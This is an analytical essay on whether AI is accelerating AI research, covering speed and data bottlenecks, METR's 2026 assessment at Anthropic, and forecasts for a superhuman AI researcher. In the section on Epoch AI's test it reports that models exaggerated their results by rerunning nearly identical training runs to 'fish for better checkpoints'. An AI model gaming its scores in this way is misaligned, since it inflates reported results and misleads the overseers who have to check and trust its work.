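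The AIs also become more able. Each would lead the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight AI company employees about a gap of roughly this kind, in research taste, and they thought one such gap made research 3.25 times as fast. Three would make it about 34 times as fast, a larger gain than all the extra copies and speed provide together. The exact figure means little, because the calculation stretches a small poll about human researchers far beyond the human range. But it suggests that late in the step, the quality of the AIs' ideas would matter more than the number of AIs.

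### What faster thinking adds

One researcher working 30 times as fast avoids the duplicated work of 30 researchers working in parallel. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, a thirtyfold gain in speed therefore has about twice the effect of a thirtyfold gain in the number of researchers. But a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish.

Suppose a study takes a person 20 days of thought and 10 days of waiting for results. The table shows how long the study would take at higher thinking speeds, and how long it would take if better-chosen experiments also halved the wait.

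| Thinking speed (human = 1) | Length of the study with 10 days of waiting | Length with 5 days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 25 days |
| 30 | 10.7 days (2.8 times quicker than a person) | 5.7 days (5.3 times) |
| 120 | 10.2 days (2.95 times) | 5.2 days (5.8 times) |
| 1 million | 10 days (3 times) | 5 days (6 times) |

Going from 30 to 120 times human speed, as in Greenblatt's estimate, saves half a day. Yudkowsky argued that physics allows a mind to think a million times as fast as a person. Such a mind would finish its thinking in under two seconds and then wait ten days. Halving the wait would save the fast AIs more time than any further increase in thinking speed.

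At 30 times human speed, the AI finishes the thinking for one study in 16 hours. If the company has enough chips to run all the experiments, the AI could do the thinking for fifteen other studies while it waits for the first result, which would raise its total output thirtyfold. But these studies must not depend on that result, so the AI is in much the same position as a team of slower copies and runs the same risk of wasted work. Ten studies that each build on the last would still take the AI 107 days, compared with 300 for a person.

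For a step to last only hours or weeks, AIs therefore need to do without most of the trial and error as well as think quickly.

### Games with free feedback

AlphaGo Zero, a program that Yudkowsky cited against Hanson, taught itself Go in three days. Its successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess after four hours of training, according to the news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AlphaZero also weakens one of Hanson's objections, that Go is a single narrow game, because the same learning algorithm mastered both Go and chess.

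But both programs did an enormous amount of trial and error very quickly, by playing against themselves, rather than replacing it with insight. The rules of a board game determine immediately and without mistakes who won, and a computer can play another game at almost no cost. Developers of self-driving cars followed a similar path, but it has taken decades because safety and practical limits restrict how often a car can try something and fail. Transformer takes this comparison from a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

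Those three days of training also leave out the time spent searching for the algorithm. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero about a year and a half after its earlier program beat Lee Sedol. The self-improvement step has to include that kind of search as well as the training.

Human learning shows that much less feedback can be enough. A teenager learns to drive with something like 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's cars needed. AI research lies somewhere between Go and driving. A researcher can measure whether a new method trains a better model, but each measurement takes chips and time, and chance affects the result.

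### From proofs to AI research

Mathematics is closer to Go, because checking a proof requires no experiment. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in 88 hours. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

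Ord points out that AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies want methods that make their models better, even if nobody can explain why they work. Working through a long list of well-defined problems is therefore much more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He gives the Transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already knew its central idea, a technique called attention. A tireless AI that knows the whole literature might be good at finding useful combinations of known ideas.

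The comparison between mathematics and AI research is stronger on ideas than on speed. An AI searching for a proof is limited mainly by how much thinking it can do, so more copies and faster thought help directly, whereas a promising idea for training AI still needs a training run. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared public discoveries in several fields and found that discoveries of security flaws in software had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat. Optimisations, probably the closest of these to AI research, had not accelerated dramatically. The paper predates the autumn's burst of mathematical results, and AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret.

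Patel answered critics later in November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader who uses AI at work every day had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that models are still worse than people at almost everything. He argued that AI research is an exception because, like mathematics, it has many goals that a computer can check, and better AI research makes the next models better in general. He noted that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job but does basically everything better than GPT-3.

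Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to define a measure that a model can't cheat on. She thinks building the data and training environments for such measures is most of the work of making general AI. Patel's main answer was pre-training loss, which is easy to check. He also suggested testing how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He cited a study he had paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which doesn't require experts from other fields.

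Pre-training loss doesn't answer Wu well, since it didn't reflect any of the large gain between GPT-4o and o3, and Lambert has argued that a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. Han's study also covers only pre-training. Patel's other measures are broader, but a company could train a model to do well on them without making it much better at anything else. The argument therefore works best for the parts of AI research that already have a trustworthy score.

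### Tests of AI as an independent researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to find a new method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with a human-invented method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

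On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. For the same training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 noted that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. This is a serious problem for a laboratory with thousands of copies, because the more copies try useless methods, the higher the best score will be by chance. Someone has to check that score, and if people do it, their speed sets the pace of research however many AIs there are.

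Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments, so a good idea was difficult to carry out even for a model that already had it.

The test compares AI with one successful human project. Most research ideas fail, so a typical human project with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the results may soon be out of date.

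Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI on research that has no ready-made score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. For each question, Claude had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and chips for experiments. The original researchers reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

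The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours because of tests too small to rule those goals out. An AI reviewer they could consult never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded to its criticisms by adding caveats.

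Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more copies or faster thinking would probably not have saved these papers.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, though a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of leading AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. Patel's case depends largely on improving such scores being enough.

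Even on tasks with a clear score, the evidence on whether AI models come up with new ideas is mixed. The AI company Prime Intellect ran several models on one such task without internet access, and none found a fundamentally new method, though they differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. Another task was to train a small image-recognition network as quickly as possible. Fable introduced new ideas, while two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly adjusted existing settings such as the length of training, according to the forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*.

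### Data beyond human ability

AIs that have surpassed the best human researchers can't learn much more from human examples. So far, companies have improved their data by filtering text, paying experts for worked examples and building training environments from human-written software. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls the best data these methods can produce the "human-quality ceiling".

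AI can produce better data where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can write many mathematical problems and keep only the ones whose answers pass a check. It can also think longer to write better examples, which its successor can then train on. AlphaZero similarly trained on games it played against itself. Making data this way takes more computing power than collecting it from people.

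New methods create a second problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code about it, but no such literature exists for a design that an AI invented last week. An AI might match human researchers on the methods it learned from them but do worse than them on its own inventions, until it generates enough examples or becomes able to learn from fewer.

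Forethought's author expects these problems to slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. For example, if three successive steps that would have taken 6, 4 and 2.7 months each take 50% longer, they take 9, 6 and about 4 months, so each is still shorter than the one before. The author would be surprised if the problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long. This holds only if the slowdown stays about the same from step to step. If each new design were harder to learn than the last, the slowdown would grow and the steps might stop getting shorter.

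Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects a longer delay. He told Transformer that much of the skill in AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded their work on camera, the first months of data wouldn't be enough, and that such setbacks could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says the work already depends on a small number of human experts.

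Reed's chip factory matters less for a software-only step, because an AI company can study every part of its own research and test its data there. His point about unwritten skills is harder to answer. Forethought accepts that there is little data showing good research taste, and that companies may have to build examples for most parts of the research process before AI can do all of it. That could delay full automation of AI research by a long time, even if progress afterwards were fast.

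## Whether AI research is already speeding up, and what that implies for the pace

Until recently people did almost all AI research, so estimates of how strongly AI could improve itself had to rely on data about human researchers. The main analysis of this kind, by Ho and Whitfill, covers three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues give its central estimates of *r*, the returns to software research, as 1.2 to 1.9. After full automation, each doubling of software would take 11% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and 28% less if it is 1.9. Chan and colleagues' forecast that progress would reach ten times today's pace within a year and a half of full automation depends on these values.

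As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the data are limited and the model is simple. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast. Under Whitfill and Wu's Cobb-Douglas condition with equal weights, an *r* measured in such years has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate with fixed chips, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central values are below 2. Once computing power stopped growing, an *r* of 1.2 would behave like 0.6 and an *r* of 1.9 like 0.95, so progress would slow down after full automation. But Davidson and Houlden raised an estimate of this kind from 1.4 to about 4 because better software also makes models smarter. The historical data alone can't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

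### Naam's calculation

In September 2026, Naam calculated that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam's main reason is that progress keeps getting harder. AI companies have kept up their pace by using exponentially more resources, and he thinks they may need better AI just to maintain it. He also argues that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is for research, because real projects are harder than tests and impressive gains in scores bring sharply diminishing returns. He cites OpenAI's own data as a sign that the self-improvement loop is weak.

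His figure can be restated as *k* from the uranium pile, here the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. If the loop needs to be five times stronger to sustain itself, *k* is 0.2. One improvement by people then leads to 0.2 more, which lead to 0.04 more, and the series adds up to 1.25. With AI, progress would be 25% faster than people could manage alone. If the loop needs to be ten times stronger, the gain is only 11%.

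Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he wants better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, was agnostic about the argument and unsure how much it mattered, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects with or without an explosion.

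Naam also saw no sign that progress was speeding up. Less than six weeks later, METR published evidence that it was.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment. They worked only from records and interviews and didn't try out the unreleased models.

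Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on this index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
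| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using other evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's team wasn't unanimous about the overall judgement.

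METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, at about the time the rest of the industry was speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. Part of Anthropic's later speed may therefore come from catching up.

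METR had access to unreleased models, and its scores for them made a lasting change in Anthropic's pace look more plausible than a single jump. It dated these newer internal models from the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Outsiders who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic had interviewed the people behind that model and credited the gains it could identify to human research, in a statement quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

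All of these scores come from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's models now get many of the benchmark questions right, which leaves less room to measure further gains. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models.

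### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that setting up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

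AI mostly helped people do research. It could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

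Four fifths of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. In terms of the uranium pile, a speed-up of 1.7 needs a *k* of about 0.4, because 1/(1 − 0.4) is roughly 1.7. That is two to four times as strong as Naam's loop, but less than half the strength a loop needs to sustain itself. METR's finding thus counts against Naam's observation that progress wasn't accelerating and against the strength he gave the loop, but not against his view that the loop is too weak to run away. The loop may not stay that weak, since *k* should rise as AI does more of the work.

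### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. According to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

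METR could still state its main conclusions, and it told readers where a redaction mattered. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that team member's work. But METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even the people who saw everything were unsure, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

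The redactions matter most for the question of how long self-improvement would take, because Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But METR wasn't confident in this finding, which applies to a company whose stock of chips keeps growing. Experiment compute could still hold back a later stage in which research labour grows a hundredfold while the stock of chips doesn't.

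METR's second source on the pace was the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, though it thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the acceleration may have been well under way by the time the public heard about it.

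### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI doubles a company's overall progress, it must be multiplying its researchers' work by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates the multiple at about ten, using a three-step argument. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so all the extra growth in effective compute has to come from faster software progress. Cotra estimated that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, but used a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. The estimate assumes that scores on the index rise in step with effective compute, as they roughly have in the past.

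The second step converts software progress into labour. Cotra assumed a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each month at the new pace takes more work than the month before. The human staff is growing at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at twice the old speed. Cotra thought the labour uplift might be about 10 after several months, though she considered substantially higher or lower values plausible.

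Naam's argument and Cotra's third step both start from the premise that research keeps getting harder. Naam therefore expects that better AI will only keep the pace steady, while Cotra reasons that if the pace has doubled despite the rising difficulty, AI must be helping a great deal.

The table repeats the first two steps with other numbers, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold to tenfold, as the estimates in the first section imply. It shows how large the labour uplift has to be before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The last column gives labour a weight of one third, as Cunningham and colleagues' spending figures imply.

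| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up of software progress | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, labour weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2.3 to 3 | 3.4 to 5.3 |
| 1.7 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 4.8 to 7.4 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 2.7 to 3.5 | 7 to 12 | 20 to 42 |

The result depends heavily on how fast Anthropic has been improving. The top row, where the uplift is only about threefold, is close to what METR's figure of 1.4 with all developers' models would imply if AI caused 80% of the increase. The result also depends on the assumption that the human workforce grew at its old rate. If the researcher who named hiring as the biggest factor was right, AI has contributed less than any of these figures suggest.

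The table is also hard to reconcile with the twofold limit on software research at an elasticity of one half and equal weights, because software progress already exceeds that limit in the lower two rows. If Cotra's first step is sound, either labour replaces compute more easily than an elasticity of one half implies, or compute has a smaller weight.

Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is like each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which is not the same as giving each of them a team of ten. With a parallel-penalty exponent of 0.5, a company would need a hundred times as many people to get the same effect, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

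### Staff reports and lines of code

Cotra noticed that her figure was close to one from Anthropic's staff, who reported in October that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The staff's figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have a poor record. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A company survey in March 2026 gave a median estimate of a fourfold productivity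 gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that the staff's work as a whole had sped up that much, and says that believing it would mean expecting powerful AI far sooner.

The amount of code people write is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer at the company contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated the uplift this would imply if a line of code were worth as much as before. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and their other work didn't speed up, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

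Kwa's result stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 whether code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for one another. If they are hard to substitute, people shift their time from coding to other work, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding itself has become about 23 times as fast. If they are easy to substitute, people spend nearly all their time coding, so an eightfold rise needs coding to be only about four times as fast.

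The value of the code is a bigger uncertainty. AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' code was very roughly 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, and correcting for that brings the uplift down to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching experiments run, and some may do so because it is fun. After allowing for these doubts, Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

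The estimates by Kwa and Cotra conflict less than they seem to. Kwa measured help with coding in the spring, while Cotra estimated help of every kind in the autumn. They also made different assumptions about what doubling the pace requires. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour has a weight of 0.55, and found that a 3.5-fold uplift would double research output. But if software progress alone has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the same formula requires an uplift of about 5 to 7, and Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find brings that close to 10.

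An uplift of 2.8 makes software research about 1.8 times as fast, which implies that AI made overall progress in the spring 1.3 to 1.45 times as fast. Outsiders had expected less. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's study, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

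### What forecasters concluded

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week of METR's report. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of its model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues noted that a speed-up of this size was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

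They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date it gives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of gains in research taste, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
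| Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use data from one company, and several rely on METR's estimate or on the staff polls, so the agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date also moved later when the forecasters kept only runs in which AI had sped up progress by just 1.2 times in May 2026. In those runs, AI's contribution grew more slowly than in most of the runs that reached 1.7 times by November.

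Others drew weaker conclusions from the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought many people were correcting forecasts they should have changed months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already said that AI was speeding up their work. He also warned that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates produce very different dates.

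For example, suppose AI raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times its old level in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The gain over the old pace would have grown 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be nearly ten times as fast as before by November 2027. If the May figure was really 1.3, the same method gives less than five times. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 is much smaller than the margin of error in either measurement.

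### Davidson's three stages

Tom Davidson separated two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's report: that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, and that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He thought the evidence was strong for the first and moderate for the second. He split the self-improvement loop into three stages and asked what the report implied about each.

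In the first stage, better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thought this stage was much stronger than he had previously believed. Scores on the index had risen by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he would have expected that to add far less labour. The comparison with *AI 2027* supports this view. Most measurable abilities developed more slowly than in the scenario, yet AI's contribution to research is now ahead of it.

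In the second stage, more labour has to produce more total research effort even though experiment compute doesn't grow any faster. Davidson changed his mind only slightly about this stage, because he still finds it plausible that compute will become a limit later. In the first version of his post, he wrote that the result ruled out strong versions of the bottleneck view that he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, he said only that it counted against the most extreme version. Algorithms that work only at larger scales are a separate worry, since Anthropic's training runs were still growing.

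In the third stage, more research effort has to produce better AI. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably came from factors other than AI, which suggests that each unit of research effort brought more progress than Davidson had thought. He now considers this stage a bit stronger. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration need another explanation for it, so they should raise their estimate of this stage by more, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster.

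Davidson concluded that the evidence points towards accelerating progress but isn't overwhelming, and that the question "could still go either way". He was less convinced than the AI Futures Project.

### An earlier start and a shorter step

Most of the November evidence concerns when the self-improvement step will start. AI could double the pace of research, and soon do all of it, even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep research accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The extrapolations to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 mostly extend trends from a period when training compute, experiments and staff were all growing, so they give almost no information about *r* after full automation.

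In some cases, the forecasts imply a short step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. If the first arrives no earlier than 2027 and the second follows before 2028, less than a year separates them. Lifland and colleagues give this a chance of between a third and two thirds. But a forecast that has both events in 2027 leaves out the cases where the first arrives on time and the second takes several more years.

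The relation between extra labour and faster software progress is the most direct evidence on how long the step would take. Davidson and Houlden's results depended mainly on the initial speed-up, for which they assumed a median of eightfold from 900 times the labour. If Anthropic's staff really have 12 times the labour, and software is improving 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast because of it, then extending the same relation to 900 times the labour gives a speed-up of about 9 to 16. That would make the step somewhat shorter than in their median case. If the staff exaggerate their uplift, the speed-up at 900 times would be higher still, since less labour would have produced the same gain. But a limit set by experiment compute would not yet show at 12 times the labour and could appear long before 900 times.

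Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it much faster than it is today. In the first version of his post, he wrote that it would be two to three times faster. At a steady three times today's pace, three years of progress would take one year.
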